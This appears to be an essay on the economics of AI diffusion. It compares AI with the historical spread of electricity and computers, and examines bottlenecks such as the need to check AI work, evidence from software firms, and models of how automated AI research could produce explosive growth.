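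Owners of the earliest electric factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor, or a few, and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Switching to electricity gained little because fuel accounted for only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, and in large plants steam was often still cheaper. Even the next step, a smaller motor for each group of machines, typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25 percent, which saved at most 0.75 percent of production costs.

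Much larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine and took out the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials travelled less. Overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been, and roofs could be lighter. The engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and said that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from firms that had chosen to switch, so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained. But even a third of the 20 percent gain would be many times the saving on fuel.

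Some engineers therefore knew about the gains by 1901. Yet electric motors supplied only 25 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1909, and they didn't reach 78 percent until 1929. A logistic curve through the figures for 1899 and 1929 has a growth rate, κ, of about 0.14 per year. At that rate, the share takes about 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 19 years even in the modest AI scenario.

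David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to the old plants, which still worked well enough that replacing them was not profitable. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment led firms to build new plants around electric power. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

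Electricity was one of several causes. The real price of power from utilities fell substantially after 1914–17, partly because political changes freed utilities from most municipal regulation and helped them build regional networks. At about the same time, war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. Hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright think the changes in technology and in the labour market reinforced each other. If so, the length of the delay depended partly on a war and an immigration law, not just on the characteristics of electric motors.

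### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory costs money before it earns any, and official statistics miss part of the spending. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this distorts measured productivity. Statisticians count a new machine as output in the year it is built, but they often miss intangible assets such as new procedures, staff training and better-organised data. A firm whose staff spend time creating these assets therefore appears to produce less with the same workforce. Once the assets are in use, the firm sells more, but the statistics still leave them out of its inputs, so it appears more productive than it is.

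Suppose a firm uses 100 units of labour and equipment a year to make 100 units of goods. For two years it diverts a tenth of these inputs to reorganisation, which creates intangible assets worth 20 units. The assets then yield a normal return of 10 percent, or 2 units a year. Assume for simplicity that they never wear out.

| Per year | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
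| Labour and equipment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goods sold | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| New intangible assets | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Services from existing intangible assets | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Productivity with intangibles counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises to 2 percent above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The last row, which divides goods plus new assets by all the inputs, including the services of the intangible assets, stays constant. If the new technology also made the firm more efficient, that would add a real productivity gain. With less spending, measured productivity might grow slowly at first instead of falling.

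Brynjolfsson and colleagues used their method to adjust American TFP for intangible assets connected with computer hardware and software. The adjusted level at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official one. Mismeasurement therefore probably explains some of the disappointment with computers. It can't explain most of the delay with electricity, though, because three-quarters of factory drive was still not electric in 1909.

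The J-curve also makes early productivity figures for AI hard to interpret. Weak figures during a period of heavy spending would be consistent with the fast account, but also with firms spending on projects that never pay off. Telling these apart requires direct evidence of what firms are building and whether it works.

### Lags across countries

Corn and electricity are famous examples partly because they make good stories, so a broader sample is useful. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention. They estimated the adoption dates from how use grew. Growth is typically fast soon after a technology arrives and slows later, so they inferred that countries where use was levelling off more sharply had adopted the technology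 more recently.

Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* shows that countries have adopted newer technologies faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. The method produced plausible and precise estimates for only about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs.

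Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, but in fewer countries, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lags for the newer technologies vary more than they would if lags were shortening steadily.

| Technology | Lag counted from | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
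| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of this variation comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but they count 4G from its commercial launch. The 4G figures also measure how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. So the contrast between 56 years and 2 years exaggerates how much faster digital technologies spread, although the coverage problem doesn't affect the short lags for personal computers and the internet.

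A country can adopt a technology soon after its invention and still not use it heavily. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that rich and poor countries had become more alike in how soon they adopted technologies but less alike in how far the technologies then spread.

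This also limits what the S-curve can predict. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. The diffusion share, d, counts uses of AI rather than users, so this finding is relevant to it. The finding may apply only partly to d, because d can't exceed 1, while electricity use per person has no such limit. Still, the history supports a logistic curve for the number of adopters much better than it supports one for d.

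### How well the comparison fits AI

AI avoids some of the main things that slowed electrification. A factory that wanted electric motors needed wiring, a supply of current and often a new building. Between 1899 and 1909, most of the motors in American factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. An office in 2026 usually already has computers and an internet connection, and it can try an AI model for a monthly fee. Most of the new equipment is in data centres, which a few companies build for everyone. The same model can also serve many trades, whereas breeders had to develop different corn for different climates. These differences should make AI's adoption lag short, as the internet's was.

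They matter less for work that depends on physical equipment. A warehouse designed for people may need new machines and a new layout before robots can do much in it, so its owner has the same reason to wait as the owner of a steam-powered factory that still worked.

Other causes of delay apply to AI much as they did to electricity and computers. Firms have procedures and software that work well enough, and replacing them is expensive and risky. If a firm adds AI to just one step that makes up a small part of its costs, it may gain as little as a mill that bought one large motor. Firms also differ in how much they could gain, and many will want to test AI on a small part of their work first, as farmers did with hybrid seed. So AI may reach most firms quickly but take much longer to change how they work.

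In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) writes that Britain gained little from steam power before 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy. Computers brought faster and larger gains than steam did in its early years, despite the complaints at the time. Kishtainy expects AI to bring benefits sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies if it follows the pattern of computers, but he thinks its full benefits will require new kinds of organisation.

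It's hard to predict from this history when AI will have spread through the economy. Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and each spread under conditions that will not recur. Larger samples give conflicting estimates. Extending the trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to all their technologies gives a typical lag of about eight years for something invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Extending the trend they fitted to inventions since 1990, which are all mobile networks, gives less than two years. Dating AI's invention to the first neural networks in the 1950s would give yet another estimate. All these figures measure only how long a technology takes to reach a country, and productivity gains can come much later. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, more than 35 years before their productivity surged.

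## What slows AI inside firms and industries

Electric motors did not raise factory output much until factories had made large changes around them, and AI models also require several steps before they add to output. If an insurer wants to use a new model to settle claims for storm damage, the developer first has to release the model. The insurer's staff then have to connect it to their records, measure how often it makes mistakes, decide who will check its decisions, and change the jobs of the people who used to make them. Someone may still have to inspect the roof in person. Any of these steps can hold up the rest, though some are much easier to speed up than others.

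### Release and old systems

Developers sometimes delay releasing a model that works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. If every model is delayed by the same amount, say six months, firms get the benefits six months later, but those benefits grow just as fast.

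Where a firm's existing systems are old, connecting a model to them can take longer and the benefit may be smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Once developers started using AI, they produced about 44 percent more pull requests (packages of proposed changes to a program) in code collections created since 2022. In older collections the rise was about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

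Firms also don't write down much of what their staff know. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gives the example of each workplace's "how we do things here" details. New employees learn these from colleagues over months, but a model has to get them from documents or a person's explanation. AI agents may eventually gather much of this information themselves.

### When only one step gets faster

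Suppose a report takes two days, one to draft and one to check. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the report takes 1.1 days, so the whole process runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if drafting took no time at all, the process would run only twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the original working time by a factor of k, the process runs

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

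| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can help with only half the work, speeding up that half 100 times instead of 10 times adds very little to the overall gain. Extending the tenfold speedup from half the work to nine-tenths of it nearly triples the overall gain. The largest gains come only when AI takes over almost all the work, as the fast account assumes.

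The formula assumes that people can move freely between the steps. Suppose ten people draft reports, ten others check them, and nobody can switch jobs. Each person handles one report a week. If AI lets every drafter produce ten a week, the checkers still approve only ten in total, so output does not rise and unchecked drafts pile up. To get the 1.8-fold gain, the firm has to move eight of the ten drafters to checking, and those eight have to be good at it.

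Few firms seem to have reorganised this thoroughly. In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), a commentary for Fortune, Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, cites a McKinsey survey in which only 21 percent of the organisations using AI had redesigned whole workflows around it. The 6 percent that credited AI with more than 5 percent of their operating profit were three times more likely to have done so. Well-run firms may be better at both redesigning workflows and profiting from AI, so the survey doesn't prove that redesign caused the profits.

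A common reply to the weak-link argument is that bottlenecks attract investment, and the example above supports it. Before AI, a tool that halved checking time would have cut the time per report from 2 days to 1.5, making the process 1.33 times as fast. Once AI has sped up drafting, the same tool cuts the time from 1.1 days to 0.6, making the process 1.83 times as fast. The firm therefore has a stronger reason to buy the tool, though whether anyone can supply one depends on which step is the bottleneck.

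### Evidence from software

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record each stage of the work, so some of the best evidence on bottlenecks comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

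AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents carry out a whole assignment alone. Together they raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by 180 percent. But they raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50 percent and the number of software releases by only 30 percent.

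The table shows how the gains shrink between writing code and releasing software.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Model's prediction for autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
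| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The predictions come from applying a formula by Demirer and colleagues one stage at a time. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. A value of σ near 0 means the two have to grow almost in step. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With those values, even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59 percent. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, and because it has two adjustable numbers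 and five results to match, a good fit is only moderate evidence for it.

The number of new applications rose in three of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional applications may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to discover them.

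The number of releases could understate the benefit if each release now contains more improvements. The study can't test this well, because it measures quality only indirectly, and it leaves out most software that firms write for their own use. The bottleneck also seems to be moving. Interactive agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests much more than the autocomplete model would predict, because they help with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as tools take over more of those stages.

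One stage of work sped up at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year, with no limits on spending. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to developers' own use of AI. The rest came from an increase that affected everyone at once, which AI may or may not have caused.

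Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept rising over time as they used it more. Pull requests also became larger, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But average spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Reviewers could not keep up as the company's number of pull requests tripled and the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The company largely dealt with this bottleneck by automating reviews, and the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

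This may have worked, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But that is a coarse measure, because bad code can cause trouble for years without anyone reversing it. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 percent of the pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

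AI can also find security flaws faster than maintainers fix them, which delays the benefit of finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws with a recorded fix and 4,866 more that the software's maintainers had been told about, so about 4 percent had a fix. That share should rise as maintainers work through the reports.

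### Checking the work

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the need to check AI's work creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. AI produces finished-looking work that may be wrong in ways only an expert would notice, so an expert has to check it wherever someone is responsible for the outcome. Frey calls the time this takes the "verification tax". Spreadsheets could spread a user's mistake and search engines could return irrelevant documents, but they did not make up arithmetic or documents, so people could switch to these faster tools without checking every result.

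Frey gives the example of the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which in 2026 filed an emergency motion containing citations that AI had invented. The opposing lawyers found them before the firm did. Frey also cites a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI, largely because they spent time prompting it, waiting for it and correcting it. That trial used tools from early 2025, so the figure is probably out of date. A year later, He and colleagues found gains well above zero, though review had become a bottleneck there too.

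Whether a firm should check AI's work depends on how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost. Suppose a check costs $500 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs $100,000. If AI makes an error in 2 percent of cases, skipping the check costs $2,000 on average, so the firm should keep checking. If better models reduce the error rate to 0.2 percent, skipping it costs only $200 on average, and the firm can stop. But if an error would cost $10 million, skipping the check costs $20,000 on average even at the lower rate, so checking remains worthwhile. As models improve, checking should therefore stop being worthwhile in much ordinary work long before it does in surgery or bridge design.

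Legal responsibility can make firms check AI's work even where the average cost of errors is low. A court may hold a lawyer or doctor to a standard of care, and an insurer may refuse to cover unchecked work. Frey thinks that widespread gains will require records of where AI's claims came from, audit trails and clear standards for how much checking is enough. A federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text written by AI. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff because AI can write first drafts, and then run short of experts who can check those drafts.

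AI can do some of the checking too, as it did at the software company. This works best when the check has a clear answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or a citation exists. It seems to work less well for judging a piece of work as a whole. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes projects for which the management scholar Ethan Mollick used Claude Fable 5.2. AI systems acting as critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed corrections, but Mollick had to judge for himself whether the results were too long, repetitive or unappealing.

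### Where mistakes are dangerous

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to spread especially slowly in highly consequential tasks. They argue that in safety-critical work, use lags decades behind innovation. Developers can't easily anticipate every situation in which a complex, hard-to-interpret model will be used, so good results in development may not carry over to ordinary use.

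*Lab vs. Life* cites a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Because it was a statistical prediction program and not a language model, its error rate is weak evidence about AI in 2026. Still, its failure in hospitals shows why a hospital would want to test a system on its own patients before relying on it.

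Such tests take time even if the model is excellent. To be 95 percent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases in a row without one. At 100 cases a week, that takes almost six years. A hundred similar hospitals sharing their results could reach that total in three weeks, although some errors would take longer to discover. The delay therefore depends on how institutions organise testing, as well as on any wait for legal approval.

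Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep supervising AI, partly because firms will find poorly controlled systems too unreliable to be worth using. They predict that a growing share of human work will be instructing and overseeing AI systems. If so, the speed of many processes will depend on the supervisors.

*Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies that people who expect faster change could make. First, AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required firms to redesign them. Second, a few bold adopters, such as start-ups or firms in lightly regulated countries, may outcompete cautious ones. Such competition seems likely to speed adoption most where customers can easily see that a product is good. Patients can't easily see a one-in-10,000 risk, so a bold hospital may gain little advantage until it has the evidence that cautious hospitals are waiting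 for.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added a condition to this framework, saying it holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Work that AI does not do

Some research steps need manual work, equipment or time, such as growing cells in a laboratory. EconoTimes reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all the work that involves no physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but would rise only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Under Amdahl's law, these limits would mean that physical work takes about 7 percent of research time in the first two fields and a quarter to a third in the other two.

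Acemoglu applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he expects AI to help most with tasks where success is easy to verify. Workers who lose those tasks would move into health care, education and skilled trades, where he thinks AI contributes little. Call centres could then become far more efficient while the economy's average productivity barely changed. His argument depends heavily on those jobs remaining hard for AI, which becomes less certain as models and robots improve.

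### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five conditions that they say must all hold for AI to produce growth above 10 percent a year within 10 to 15 years:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a large share of their income on what AI produces.
3. The extra output finds buyers, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents driven by AI do not destroy much economic value.
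5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

Bottlenecks limit how far automation can raise output, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly automation happens. Suppose every task is essential and AI takes over 30 percent of them at no cost. If the displaced workers all move to the other 70 percent, those tasks get 1/0.7 times as much labour, and output rises by 43 percent. The economy grows by about 20 percent a year if this takes two years, but by only 1.8 percent a year if it takes 20.

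This helps explain why economists who all accept bottlenecks can reach very different conclusions. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that growth in Epoch AI's model could exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach far lower figures in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of how weak links restrain growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) cites their estimates that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

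AI's effect on growth depends on the share of spending that goes to the goods it makes, and the economist William Baumol observed that this share often falls as goods become cheaper. Suppose goods made by AI account for half of all spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, while nothing else grows. The economy then grows by 15 percent a year, but if the share of spending on those goods falls to a tenth, growth drops to 3 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* concludes that the limit on growth may be "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For Moll and Imas, this category includes messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them.

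Workers are also customers, so automation that cuts wages could leave firms with fewer buyers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, traces a version of this worry to the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a mass-market economy must decline if automation takes away most people's wages. Decline is not inevitable, since the income would go to the owners of the machines, who could spend or invest it. But they might save more of it than workers would have, and firms have little reason to build new capacity if they doubt that anyone will buy the output.

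The five conditions are probably not all strictly necessary. For example, cyber incidents could destroy much value but only reduce growth from 14 percent to 12 percent. The conditions are also related, because AI that automated research might speed up automation everywhere else. Treating them as independent would therefore make rapid growth look less likely than it is. The list is more useful for identifying where a forecast of rapid growth could fail.

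Moll has bet $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill that American output per head will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. Imas is not part of the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Moll comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent, so the bet shows only that he thinks the chance is lower than that.

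Moll and Imas also note that GDP may not fully capture the gains in people's welfare from AI. If a free AI model gives someone better medical advice than they could previously afford, for example, their life may improve a great deal while measured output hardly changes. Slow GDP growth would then understate the benefits of AI, but it would still count against forecasts of double-digit GDP growth.

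## How AI could shorten the delay

Much of the delay inside firms comes from the work of connecting systems, running tests and redesigning jobs. Earlier technologies did little of this work. An electric motor, for example, couldn't plan a new factory. AI can do some of it, such as writing the software that connects an AI agent to a firm's records. The case for rapid impact rests largely on this difference and on the possibility that AI will take over the research that improves AI.

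### Upgrades and integration

Most offices get AI through devices they already own, and they get improvements the same way. A factory owner in 1920 had to buy a new motor to benefit from a better design, but an AI developer can replace the model behind a service for all customers at once. In the simple formula, an upgrade that raises the gain per use, a, from 0.30 to 0.45 increases the productivity gain from existing uses by half, without any firm having to decide again to adopt. A hospital or bank may still want to test the new model first.

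Connecting AI to a firm's systems is usually a bigger obstacle than getting access to a model, and AI agents could do much of that work. Suppose a firm would save $300,000 a year by using AI to process orders, but would first have to spend $2 million, including $1.5 million on software work such as cleaning data and connecting databases. The project would take 6.7 years to pay for itself, so many firms would reject it. If agents cut the cost of the software work by 80 percent, the total would fall to $800,000 and the payback time to 2.7 years. A drop this large could lead many firms to adopt AI at about the same time.

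The other $500,000 pays for tasks that cheaper software work doesn't remove, such as deciding who may see customers' data and agreeing on new duties with staff. An AI agent may find that two price lists conflict, but someone with authority has to decide which one applies.

Agents are also still uneven at technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve finished models. Connecting an order system is probably easier than writing such code, but an ordinary firm has fewer experts than OpenAI to notice and correct the agents' mistakes.

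### New firms

A new firm built around AI has no old procedures to replace. It may also be able to grow by running more copies of the same agents instead of hiring and training many people. If such firms take customers from established ones, an industry can change even if few existing firms reorganise.

AI-based firms could still take years to win a large share of a market. Suppose they start with 0.1 percent and double their share every year. After five years they have 3.2 percent. If their costs are 30 percent lower than other firms' costs, the industry's average cost has fallen by only about 1 percent. Their share passes half after nine years, or after four and a half if it doubles every six months. Established firms would probably respond well before then by cutting prices, copying the new methods or buying the new firms, which would spread the gains sooner.

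Demirer and colleagues' study of software marketplaces suggests that AI helps more with creating a product than with winning customers. New firms are likely to replace established ones fastest where customers can switch easily and a firm needs little equipment, as in translation or advertising. Replacement is likely to be slower in banking, where a new firm needs a licence and depositors' trust, and in hospital care, where it needs buildings.

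### Missing capability or friction

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people blame slow diffusion for problems that really come from weaknesses in the models. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that the largest American companies hadn't transformed their work with AI because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models, not because their management was stodgy. The main ability he found missing was continual learning, which lets a worker keep improving through experience on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but very useful after six months of corrections, while a model typically starts its next assignment without having learned from the last one.

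Patel put the argument more bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he called diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He compared adopting AI with hiring, which companies do all the time even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An AI worker as able as a person could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, share what other copies had learned, and come with a known record. He argued that firms should therefore find such workers easier to take on than people, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on them if they existed.

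If Patel is right, slow uptake in the past is a poor guide to how fast a more capable system would spread. Programmes to encourage adoption would also achieve little until that system arrived. But his argument doesn't imply it will arrive soon, and in December 2025 he expected it within "the next decade or two".

In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave what may be the best reply. He pointed out that individual developers and start-ups had adopted Anthropic's coding tool sooner than large companies, which first needed approval from their legal and security staff. Since everyone could buy the same tool, limits on what it could do can't easily explain why large companies were slower.

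The comparison with hiring also leaves out the employment contracts, professional licences and insurance that help settle who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. Firms are still working out equivalents for AI. A new employee also usually fills an existing position, whereas the largest gains from electricity came from reorganising the factory. A company that suddenly acquired AI able to do the work of ten thousand excellent clerks might take years to find good uses for it.

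Both explanations are probably partly right, and tracking how use changes after a new model appears could help tell them apart. If capability is the main limit, use should jump soon after a model gains the missing ability, even in cautious firms. If friction is the main limit, firms doing similar work with the same model should continue to differ in how much they use it. Models may not need a breakthrough to learn on the job. A developer could train a general model further on legal work, then on one country's law, then on one firm's files. Firms have less reason to pay for this while better general models appear every few months.

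### When research improves the researcher

The mechanisms described so far would bring forward the gains from a given level of AI. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement must bring the next one sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops that could do this. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together outweigh the fact that new ideas tend to get harder to find, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

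A simpler model with only one kind of research shows how such a condition arises. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, or how much AI work a given amount of computing can do, and let R be research effort. With suitable units,

growth rate of S = R^λ / S^β.

Here λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next. If people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to S, because more efficient software lets the same machines run more AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

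Small differences in λ and β can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of S takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, S doubles infinitely many times in the model within seven and a half years. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last.

The economic loop can make progress accelerate when it would otherwise slow. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, progress from software research alone would slow down. But if each 1 percent improvement in software also raises output by 0.3 percent, and companies increase their research computing in line with output, then R grows with S^1.3. The exponent becomes 1.3 × 0.5 − 0.6, or +0.05, so progress accelerates. This loop depends on adoption, because software that few firms use adds little to output. Investors can temporarily reduce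 this dependence by paying for computing in advance.

Links between sectors have a similar effect. Better software can help design chips, and better chips provide more computing for software research. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies its own growth rate by 2^(−0.1), and each doubling of chip efficiency multiplies its own by 2^(−0.3). Each sector would slow down by itself. But if each doubling in one sector also multiplies the other's growth rate by 2^0.2, the two can accelerate together, because the product of the cross-sector exponents (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) exceeds the product of the exponents that slow each sector (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, ignoring signs).

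Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation of their model to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research, together with only 5 percent automation in the other sectors, produces a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite output. Since output can't be infinite, the result means that growth becomes extremely fast before some limit outside the model slows it. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, for example, the limit on a process's speed doubles each time the share of the work left to people halves.

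No one knows well how strong these loops are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Extra researchers speed progress only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. There may not be a million such tasks for a million AI researchers. In the simple model, λ would then fall as research effort grew, possibly below β. The article still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, but argues that the usual empirical case for one is weaker than it looks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration but leaves measuring it with economic feedback included to future work.

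### Why the models disagree

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), whose default settings gave the highest forecast in Cunningham's list, more of the feedback comes through investment. More computing and better algorithms let AI do more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing and research. GATE's adjustment costs make investing very quickly more expensive than investing gradually, which slows this feedback but doesn't stop it.

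The three-scenario model by Korinek and colleagues includes hardly any of this. Anton Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the one on explosive growth, so the papers' very different results are better read as answers to different questions than as rival estimates.

| | Korinek and colleagues | GATE | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves AI | Assumed in advance | Investment in computing and algorithms | Research, including research by AI |
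| What holds growth back | Limited use and bottlenecks | Adjustment costs, among other limits | Ideas becoming harder to find |
| Result | 0.6% more useful ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario | About 30 points of extra annual growth on default settings | Singularity within six years in one simulation |

### Evidence from AI companies

AI is already speeding up AI research, though it's hard to say by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on computing, staffing, and released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth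 in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit an unchanged trend with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. But readers have to take much of the argument on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

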